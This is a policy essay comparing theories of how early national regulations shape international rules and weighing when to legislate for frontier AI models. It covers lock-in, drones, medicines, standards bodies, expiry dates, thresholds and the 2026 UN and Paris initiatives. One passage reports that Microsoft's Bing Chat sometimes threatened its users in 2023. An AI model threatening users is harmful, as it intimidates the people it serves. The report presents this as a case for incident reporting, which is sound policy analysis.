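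It is less clear that lock-in kept the early nuclear rules in place. Rabitz treats the small changes after Chernobyl as evidence of lock-in, but lock-in is also supposed to explain why the changes were small, so the argument is partly circular. Governments may simply have opposed foreign inspections of their power stations, perhaps as strongly in the 1950s as after Chernobyl. Rabitz also cites the view that the core rules followed the nuclear industry's preferences, but a powerful industry can secure the rules it prefers without lock-in. The dates also fit the lock-in explanation poorly, because governments signed binding treaties on liability for nuclear accidents in 1960 and 1963, when nuclear power was barely a decade old.

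The nuclear case therefore supports the second half of the theory, that later rules tend to repeat earlier ones, better than it supports the first. It is also of limited use for judging national rules, because the standards that became hard to change came from an international agency.

### Which regulators were ready first

Bach and Newman (2008), in *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*, attribute influence to regulatory capacity, meaning expert staff, a single coherent authority and the power to punish, above all by keeping a product off the market. When only one large market has such a regulator, they expect its rules to reach foreign producers too. When both have one, they expect the regulators to cooperate, and when neither does, they expect firms to settle matters among themselves. An early lead can fade because the other market can build its own regulator.

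They compare two products that the same countries buy and sell in large quantities:

| | Medicines | Cosmetics |
|---|---|---|
| Early, capable regulator | The American FDA, which must approve each new drug | The European Community, with lists of banned and restricted ingredients from 1976 |
| The other side | Safety reporting run by industry in Britain and Germany into the 1960s | Ingredient reviews run by industry in the United States |
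| Share of world sales | EU 37.8 per cent and US 31.1 per cent in 1990; EU 27.8 and US 49.1 in 2003 | Western Europe 29 per cent and North America 21 per cent in 2006 |
| Whose rules prevailed | American until the 1990s, then more balanced | European |

The FDA's reputation owed much to its refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness and that harmed more than 8,000 infants around the world. Foreign companies had to meet American testing and production requirements to sell medicines in the United States, and the FDA inspected their factories abroad. European governments then slowly built their own regulators, and the EU created a medicines agency in the 1990s. From 1991 the American, European and Japanese authorities worked on common guidelines, and in 1992 the FDA copied the European practice of charging companies for reviews.

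American dominance ended while the American share of the market was growing, so market size does not easily explain its end. The growing capacity of European regulators may be only part of the explanation. The average time needed to develop a drug in the United States rose from 8.1 years in the 1960s to 14.2 in the 1980s, and American companies complained that slow approvals put them at a disadvantage. These pressures might have led the FDA to look abroad for ideas even if European regulators had stayed weak.

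In cosmetics, Bach and Newman found that the FDA had little expertise and, apart from colourings, no power to approve products before sale. The ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations copied the European ingredient lists into their own rules in 2003, with help from experts sent by the EU. American and European regulators did cooperate on alternatives to animal testing, the one area where the United States had set up a capable body. This is good evidence for the theory, because the country and the industry are the same and only the regulatory capacity differs.

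Data protection fits this explanation best of the cases in the table. Europe had supervisory authorities and the United States had no general equivalent, so European officials could make demands and US officials had no comparable law with which to respond. Drones fit poorly because EASA's three categories of flight appear in the foreword of an international standard, even though EASA had no power over small drones until 2018, years after the FAA and national authorities had begun regulating them.

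The theory leaves out the capacity of the countries that copy a rule. In recombinant DNA research, the American tables had an advantage over the British system because they needed fewer experts.

Modified crops are another problem, because both sides had capable regulators and ended up in a trade dispute. Newman and Posner partly address this in *Putting the EU in Its Place* by adding a second condition, the strength of the international institutions in the field. Where regulators are evenly matched and institutions are strong, a government has to build a coalition under those institutions' rules, and a government with unusual preferences will struggle. This describes the crop dispute fairly well, since Europe's allies in the Protocol talks could not help it before a WTO panel. However, the framework predicts only which strategy a government will choose, not whether it will work.

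### The Brussels effect and its limits

The Brussels effect, named by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, depends on the size of the European market and on firms preferring to sell the same product in every country. Firms that follow EU rules everywhere may also ask their own governments to adopt those rules, so that competitors at home bear the same costs.

EU cosmetics rules changed many American products, but not all of them. Bach and Newman report that many American firms found it cheaper to use European-approved ingredients in everything they made. Others kept selling Americans products with phthalates, a group of chemicals the EU had banned from cosmetics. Revlon, Estée Lauder and L'Oréal stopped using phthalates after American campaigners advertised against them, evidently because unhappy customers worried the companies more than the cost of a second recipe.

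DJI's lighter drone for Japan was a similar case, since it needed only a smaller battery. Firms often make separate versions of a product when doing so costs little, so the Brussels effect should be strongest for rules that require major changes to how a firm designs or makes something.

Data protection is the only case in the table where market size explains much. The recombinant DNA guidelines spread before anyone sold a product made with the technique. The United States did not adopt Europe's approach to regulating crops, despite the size of Europe's food market. Germany's market was too small to lead other countries to adopt its driverless-vehicle rules.

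### Who drafts first

Influence can also depend on when people join the drafting. ISO and the IEC develop standards in stages, and a committee normally cannot reopen a question it has decided. Mattli and Büthe (2003) argue in *Setting International Standards* that firms have an advantage when their national standards system fits this process. European countries usually have one national standards body, organised much like ISO. The United States has several hundred, which compete with one another, sell their standards for income and share news of international projects only with their members. The paper describes the resulting European advantage as "largely accidental", since nobody designed the national systems for this purpose.

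Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, surveyed firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses from industries such as chemicals, steel and medical devices. 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a proposed standard by the public enquiry, the last chance to change its technical content, compared with just under 70 per cent of American firms. After allowing for size, exports and several other differences, European firms were 11.5 percentage points less likely to say they rarely or never took part in standard-setting. Few European or American firms asked their governments to intervene, so political power seems to have mattered less in standards committees than early information.

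The survey is more than twenty years old and relies on firms' own accounts of their influence. It also concerns private standards, and none of the first international rules in the table came from ISO or the IEC, so the table cannot properly test the theory. The closest parallel is the German proposal for faster automated lane keeping, where the delegates also benefited from proposing a text early.

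In *Timing as a source of regulatory influence*, Lall objects that theories of capacity and fit divide winners from losers by country, although both often come from the same country. Lall instead looks at who knows the officials. In highly technical fields, regulators rely on a few outside experts, who hear of new projects early and help write the first drafts. By the time others see a draft, the officials have put so much work into it that they are reluctant to start again.

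The world's largest banks began lobbying in 1997 for permission to use their own risk models, before formal talks had started on Basel II, the accord on how much capital banks must hold as a cushion against losses. Small American banks and several developing countries objected after the second draft appeared in 2001, but their objections changed little. A study by the committee that wrote the accord estimated that banks using the advanced models could hold up to 26.7 per cent less capital, while banks on the standard method would need 1.7 per cent more.

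Lall's other example is an interim accounting rule. In 1998 the international accounting committee hastily adopted IAS 39, under which companies recorded some financial instruments at market value and others at their purchase price. Accountants from English-speaking countries, where market values were popular, set up a group to prepare the permanent version. More than half of its 20 members worked or had worked for the four largest accounting firms, and the group proposed market values for virtually all financial instruments. The committee's successor board based its 2002 draft on this proposal. French banks protested and President Chirac wrote to the European Commission, but the board made only minor changes.

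One side used the time the interim standard provided to draft its replacement. Governments could still resist. The EU at first left the disputed option out of its own law, but it accepted a slightly modified version a year later. In any field, who prepares an interim rule's successor may matter more than when the rule expires.

Drones also fit Lall's account, since a small task force that included large companies chose the 250-gram limit that later rules kept. The recombinant DNA guidelines fit less well. Scientists with close ties to NIH wrote them, but the same community got them substantially loosened by 1979, despite the work invested in the first version. Early rules seem to last when the insiders who wrote them continue to support them.

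### International standards that change national law

International standards also influence national law, and sometimes the evidence supports influence only in this direction. WTO rules give governments a legal reason to use international standards. Büthe and Mattli add a commercial reason: when large developing countries such as India and Brazil base their regulations on ISO and IEC standards, American firms have to follow those standards to sell there, even if American practice differs.

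Newman and Posner's *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation* covers six areas of EU financial law that legislators tried to reform around the turn of the century, after long disagreement between member states. Three areas (accounting, bank capital and the supervision of financial conglomerates) had a non-binding international standard to draw on, and EU law moved closer to American practice in all three. The other three (insurance, company law and trading in financial instruments) had no suitable standard, and EU law moved closer to American practice only in trading.

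A government that would never agree to copy British or American rules could plausibly accept the same content from an international body, because it looks neutral and is already written. In 1995 the European Commission warned that revising the EU's own accounting directives would take a long time, since some governments might reopen parts they disliked. An international standard let reformers avoid that dispute.

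However, six issues are a small sample, and regulators may have managed to write international standards on the issues where agreement was easiest. American and British regulators had also shaped many of these standards, so some of the apparent international influence on Europe was national influence passed on through an international body. That body still mattered, because its neutral label helped the standards gain influence in Europe.

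The number of competing international standards also seems to matter. *A “Conveyor Belt” From International Standards to Domestic Regulation* (Hale, Lecavalier and colleagues, 2026) compared climate rules in Brazil, China, the EU, Britain and the United States. International standards on what companies disclose about climate risk were converging, and national disclosure rules became stricter in all five. Standards for carbon credits were fragmented, and national rules on credits varied more. Officials can learn from a clear international standard or use it to justify a policy, and firms may lobby for it to avoid complying with several different ones. Both have less reason to do so when several standards compete.

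Germany and China both drew on UN texts for their national rules on automated driving while taking part in the UN negotiations. A country can therefore both supply and copy international rules in the same decade, sometimes in the same field.

### What five cases can show

There are five cases and at least as many explanations, so almost any explanation fits one or two of them. Capacity, market size and early drafting also tend to occur together, because a country with a large market can afford more regulators and send more of them to Geneva. The comparison of medicines and cosmetics is therefore more useful than its size suggests, because it covers different regulators in the same countries.

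A second problem is that the choice of cases probably makes early rules in the table look more influential than they usually are. People remember the 1976 guidelines and the Swedish data law because other countries had to respond to them. An early national rule that no one copied and no international body noticed would leave little to write about, so it would rarely enter a comparison like this one. A fairer test would take every new technology that governments regulated in a given year, such as 1985, and follow all the rules.

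Shared experts make it hard to establish which rules influenced which, even within a single case. European scientists sat in on the drafting of the American DNA guidelines that Europe then copied. EASA took part in the panel that wrote the international drone standards. In accounting, the lead writer of a discussion paper on paying staff in shares later led the international project on the same subject. When one person helps to write both texts, it is more useful to ask whose ideas that person brought than which text influenced the other.

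Nobody can rerun the negotiations without the early rule, so the best substitute is evidence about the process, such as a rejected alternative or the date a delegation changed its position. Lall points out that rival theories often predict the same winner, so knowing who won does not establish why. The process evidence is strongest for the 250-gram limit, because EASA named the limit's source.

None of the theories explains very well why one part of a rule survives and another disappears. The examples suggest, though this is only a conjecture, that rules requiring an official to decide each case tend to be replaced when the cases multiply. This happened to Sweden's permits for computer files and to the FAA's exemptions for individual drone operators. The requirement to approve every new medicine or modified crop has lasted much longer, and there are far fewer of those. Numbers and lists are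 very easy to reuse, so they can remain in use after the system that produced them has ended.

### The conditions for lasting influence, and the AI laws

The evidence is strongest for early participation in the international drafting, with a usable text and people who understand it. The standards survey, the financial cases and the German proposal on lane keeping all suggest that this helps a rule last. It also helps if the regulator can keep products out of a desirable market, as medicines, cosmetics and data transfers show. Somewhat weaker evidence suggests that other countries are more likely to adopt a rule if they can use it without building the same institutions. Legislating first does not seem to be enough on its own.

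The EU comes closest to meeting these conditions with its AI Act. The EU has a large market, and the Commission can now fine the providers of newer general-purpose models. Its standards bodies have the single voice that Mattli and Büthe describe, and they have agreements to draft standards jointly with ISO and the IEC. But the Commission has yet to show how it will use its powers, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, and the first finished standard is too closely tied to the Act for other jurisdictions to adopt easily.

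China's regulator has plenty of capacity. Other governments could borrow its testing method without the political content, but they would need officials or laboratories to check the results. Each filing also needs its own decision, and deciding case by case has tended to become impractical as numbers grow. A country that required filing only for the most powerful models would have much less work.

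The American states' computing threshold is the easiest rule for other countries to copy, because they can adopt a number without building anything. The states' requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports are harder to spread, because state officials cannot represent the United States in UN negotiations and a private national body holds the American seat at ISO. Someone else would have to propose these requirements, and the present federal government prefers a voluntary scheme. Companies that already publish safety frameworks may be more willing, but they would also choose which parts to propose.

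## When to legislate for frontier AI models

Governments that have not yet passed a law on frontier models can now study the laws of those that have, along with several decades of experience with older technologies, but they still get conflicting advice. Some researchers want legislation soon, while companies are still forming their habits. Others want better evidence of harm first. A third group would legislate now but include expiry dates, or triggers that change the rules when specified events occur.

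### Acting while choices are still open

After vetoing California's 2024 bill on frontier models, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that early design choices create lasting path dependence and that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", though it takes no position on any particular bill.

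Its main example is the internet, whose first protocols served a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by 1976, but officials dealt with incidents one at a time. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but many of the weaknesses were still in place when the internet became a commercial technology.

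The example shows that a technology can lock in without any regulation, so waiting also has risks. It is weaker evidence that an early law would have helped. The 1976 article that Bommasani and colleagues cite included cheaper hardware among its remedies. A legislature acting on the best advice of that year would have written rules for shared mainframes and might have fixed the wrong problem.

### Waiting for better evidence

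Advocates of waiting argued their case most clearly in 2024. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand "the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Seventeen researchers argued in an article that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Rishi Bommasani was a lead author of both that article and the California report, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The report mostly recommends transparency, which commits a government to relatively little.

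By 2026 the American federal government had in effect chosen to wait before legislating. In September President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The same article describes a split in the industry: the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose slowing down, but some executives with ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have called for slower development.

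The best argument for waiting is that lawmakers may be wrong about where the danger comes from. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what happens to rules based on training computation if new abilities start to come from other sources. Regulators could then no longer conveniently focus on a few big companies with enormous training runs. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA had a similar problem because their drafters overestimated the danger.

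*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that companies hold much of the evidence, so it does not simply accumulate while governments wait. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers learned little from the incident.

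Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that a lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list fifteen goals for process rules, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

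This is a good answer to Casado, but Casper and colleagues take the downsides too lightly. They consider the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, and they answer the slippery-slope worry by saying stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The 250-gram drone limit is a counterexample, since regulators seem to have extended it beyond registration mainly because it was already available.

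### Legislating with a way out

Others take a middle position and would legislate now, expecting to correct the rules later. In *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Urs Gasser described this approach as "tentative governance", in which officials can easily update rules and eventually revoke them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, argues that frontier systems already appear powerful enough to justify their own rules, and calls for a regulator that can adapt those rules so that they do not "ossify". *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends several compatible instruments over one exhaustive statute, with reviews linked to risk and capability thresholds.

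With interim rules, legislators do not have to know whether a rule is right, as long as they make mistakes easy to find and correct. But a promise to fix a law later makes it easier to pass a bad one, and the people who made the promise may be out of office when the law needs fixing.

The House draft shows another problem, because its temporary provision is a three-year ban on state AI laws, which stops other legislatures from acting. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An expiry date does not answer that objection, because those three years could be when adequate rules are most needed.

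### A worked illustration

A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. The numbers here are invented. Let *H* be the harm a government avoids by acting now, *p* the chance that its early design is wrong, and *q* the chance that a wrong design locks in. Let *K* be the cost of an error that locks in and *R* the cost of correcting one that does not. Acting now pays if

*H* > *p*[*qK* + (1 − *q*)*R*]

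Suppose *H* = 10, *p* = 0.5, *K* = 40 and *R* = 5. The right-hand side becomes 17.5*q* + 2.5, so acting now is better when *q* is below about 0.43. A government with an even chance of designing the rule correctly should still act if it is reasonably confident it can undo a mistake.

The result depends heavily on *H*, the avoided harm. If *H* is 5 instead of 10, *q* has to be below about 0.14. Casado and the supporters of early laws might therefore agree about lock-in and disagree only about how much harm there is to avoid.

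The formula also measures the value of flexibility. With *q* = 0.5, the expected loss from error is 11.25, which is more than *H*, so the government should not act. If a review clause lowers *q* to 0.3, the expected loss falls to 7.75 and acting becomes worthwhile.

The formula's largest omission is that it compares acting now with never acting, when the usual alternative is to act later. Suppose that *q* is 0.3, and that waiting a year reduces the harm avoided from 10 units to 7 but lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.3. Acting now yields 10 − 7.75 = 2.25, and waiting yields 7 − 4.65 = 2.35, so waiting is slightly better. If the government learns less in that year and *p* falls only to 0.4, waiting yields just 0.8. The choice therefore depends on whether a year of waiting produces a year's worth of evidence, which Casper and colleagues doubt.

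Influence on other states is also missing. When other states copy a rule, a good one prevents harm in more places and a bad one is harder to withdraw. South Korea's use of a computing threshold that matches a provisional American one suggests that rules can spread quickly.

The formula works least well for irreversible harm. If someone uses a model to help start a pandemic, no later law can undo the deaths, and an average over good and bad outcomes is a poor guide. Locked-in rules are usually less permanent. Japan and Britain, for example, both lowered their weight limits for drones after manufacturers had designed products around the old ones. This difference is a reason to legislate early, but only against irreversible dangers and only with rules that would reduce them.

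### How quickly the rules would age

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

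Doubling every 3.6 months means roughly a tenfold increase each year. The table shows the growth at that rate over the length of several procedures, including one from 1976 for comparison.

| Procedure | Length | Growth in time horizons at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Longest period for objections to a new EU computing threshold | 6 months | 3 times |
| UN secretary-general's timetable for a global framework | 12 months | 10 times |
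| EU postponement of duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 16 months | 22 times |
| First full revision of the American recombinant DNA guidelines | 30 months | About 320 times |
| Ban on state AI laws in the House draft | 36 months | About 1,000 times |

The last row also shows why extrapolation is risky. A thousandfold increase would turn 27 hours into nearly 14 years of full-time work, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long.

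The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were less stable, as a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

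A doubling of the time horizon is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

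*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to read economic effects directly from the chart. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who can try a hundred times does not need a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

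Even if frontier AI progressed much more slowly, it would outpace most legislatures. Rapid progress brings harm closer but also makes an early law more likely to be badly designed, so the pace alone does not settle when to act. It does favour duties that are less likely to become outdated. A rule that protects whistleblowers or requires incident reports will make as much sense in three years as it does now, whereas a list of tests that a model must pass may be obsolete before the law takes effect.

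### Do expiry dates lead to a real review?

The evidence on this is thin and consists mostly of individual examples, which do not encourage much faith in the date alone.

The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about attacks with one another and with the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, just before a budget dispute shut down the government, and Congress revived it for a few weeks in the November bill that ended the shutdown. The House AI draft would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The expiry date forced Congress to act, but Congress mostly postponed the decision.

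The surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 are a more mixed case. Congress attached an expiry date to sixteen provisions and in 2006 made fourteen of them permanent. It then kept extending the power that intelligence agencies used to collect phone records in bulk. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, the power was expiring again and Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped critics because the power would lapse if Congress did nothing, but they also needed the new information from Snowden and enough votes.

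As is more common with temporary laws, the German government now wants to extend its electric mobility act and make it permanent. Those who benefit from a temporary law know when it will expire and prepare for that date.

An expiry date may also weaken a frontier AI safety law, because the developers it regulates only have to prevent a vote on renewal. Expiry dates protect the public from temporary surveillance powers because the agency that wants to keep such a power must persuade the legislature to renew it. A legislature could reduce the problem for AI by keeping the old rules in force until it has voted on their replacement, but the expiry date would then be little more than a review clause.

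Review clauses are gentler and easier for officials to ignore. NIH's promise of yearly reviews did little at first to change its recombinant DNA guidelines. California's yearly review of what counts as a frontier model, first due by 1 January 2027, will be an early test of review clauses for AI.

The quality of a review also depends on the information available to it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that adaptive rules need a steady supply of current information about the systems they govern. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reports of harmful incidents partly for this reason. A legislature that wants a serious review in 2029 should therefore require these reports now.

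### Thresholds, triggers and equivalence

Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as change its value. Raising or lowering a training computation threshold does not help if training computation no longer tracks danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and questions whether the individual model is the right thing to regulate, since "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". It proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models instead. Such rules would stay relevant for longer, because companies change more slowly than models, but they could miss a small firm that reaches the frontier cheaply.

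Casper and colleagues defend computation and cost as temporary criteria until government agencies can evaluate models well. This is reasonable, but someone must be responsible for ending their use. The European Commission can adjust its computing threshold but had not done so by July 2026. A better clause would require officials to decide each year whether to keep the old figure, and to publish their reasons if they do.

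Legislators can also tie a duty to an event, as developers' own safety policies already do. In February 2025 Anthropic warned that its next model might need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In May it added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Its policy called for them if the company could not show that the model was safe enough, even without proof that it was dangerous.

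A statute could use the same test, which would avoid a long argument about proof. But it would depend on measurements that are "getting harder", according to the full title of METR's November report. The company would also normally run the tests, and it has an interest in the result. A legal trigger of this kind therefore needs an outside evaluator with access to the model, or it becomes, in effect, a voluntary commitment.

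Equivalence clauses make it easier to move to a better rule, because companies can switch to a foreign or federal one without waiting for a repeal, though they don't help a government find out that its own rule is wrong. How well they work depends on who decides what is equivalent, as companies learned when the EU's highest court annulled Safe Harbor and the Privacy Shield. A clause for frontier models should at least specify in advance which features must match, such as outside testing and incident-reporting deadlines.

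### International texts that could take up national rules

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 and that countries outside Europe can join. Parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks and give people a remedy. They must address the risks from private companies too, but they can choose how. The convention has no computing threshold or chapter on frontier models, so it would leave most national rules on them in place. It could still influence those rules through the regular meetings of its parties.

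Two newer United Nations bodies deal with AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to give every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give them all the same evidence. Neither can bind a government. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, at the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urges governments and investors to build AI capacity in poorer countries.

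The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If governments take this up, drafters will need a starting text within months, and existing laws and codes are the obvious candidates. That would favour the EU, China and California over any country that begins drafting in 2027. However, a secretary-general can only ask governments to act, and the UN regulation on driverless vehicles took several years even though an established forum already existed.

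The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is more specific about frontier models. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, even during training.

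Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. The declaration is not a treaty and sets no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

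One provision could nevertheless help national rules spread to other countries. It commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. If Japan recognised a European standard for testing frontier models, the declaration would support applying that standard in Japan, although only Japanese law could make it compulsory. The Paris text also gives a role to an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI. Shared test methods are probably the most likely to spread through this network, because scientists can agree on how to measure a risk while ministers are still negotiating the acceptable level.

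Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring the United States and China into the talks, which the Paris signatories could not do, but it would almost certainly weaken the text.

### Whether countries need a common rule

Some writers think governments should stop aiming for coherent global rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that 2025 ended hope of such rules, and that this is not a failure. In its view, the important decisions will be made where people use AI, in banks, laboratories, hospitals and city governments, and these differ from country to country.

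Another argument for variety is that if every country adopts the same early design and it is wrong, nobody has a working alternative. In the 1970s, Britain's case-by-case approach to recombinant DNA gave European governments something to compare with the American tables. In the worked illustration, different national rules lower *K*, because an error in one country does not lock in everywhere.

The usual objection is that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, says governments and companies have to balance this risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. He expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs and harmonise rules among themselves, but thinks conflicting interests and high stakes will push others towards isolation. The Paris Call already looks a little like such a club.

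Gasser suggests that countries could keep different laws but align particular tools, such as methods of risk assessment. A developer could then run one set of tests and submit the results to several regulators, who would each apply their own limits.

Governments have much better reason to accept fragmented rules for uses of AI than for frontier models. If Brazil and Norway have different rules for software that approves loans, the consequences mostly stay in those countries. But if one country lets a developer release a model that can help people make biological weapons, other countries' rules will not protect them. Governments can tolerate different forms, fines and deadlines for frontier developers indefinitely, but they have much less reason to accept a gap in which no competent authority checks the most dangerous models.
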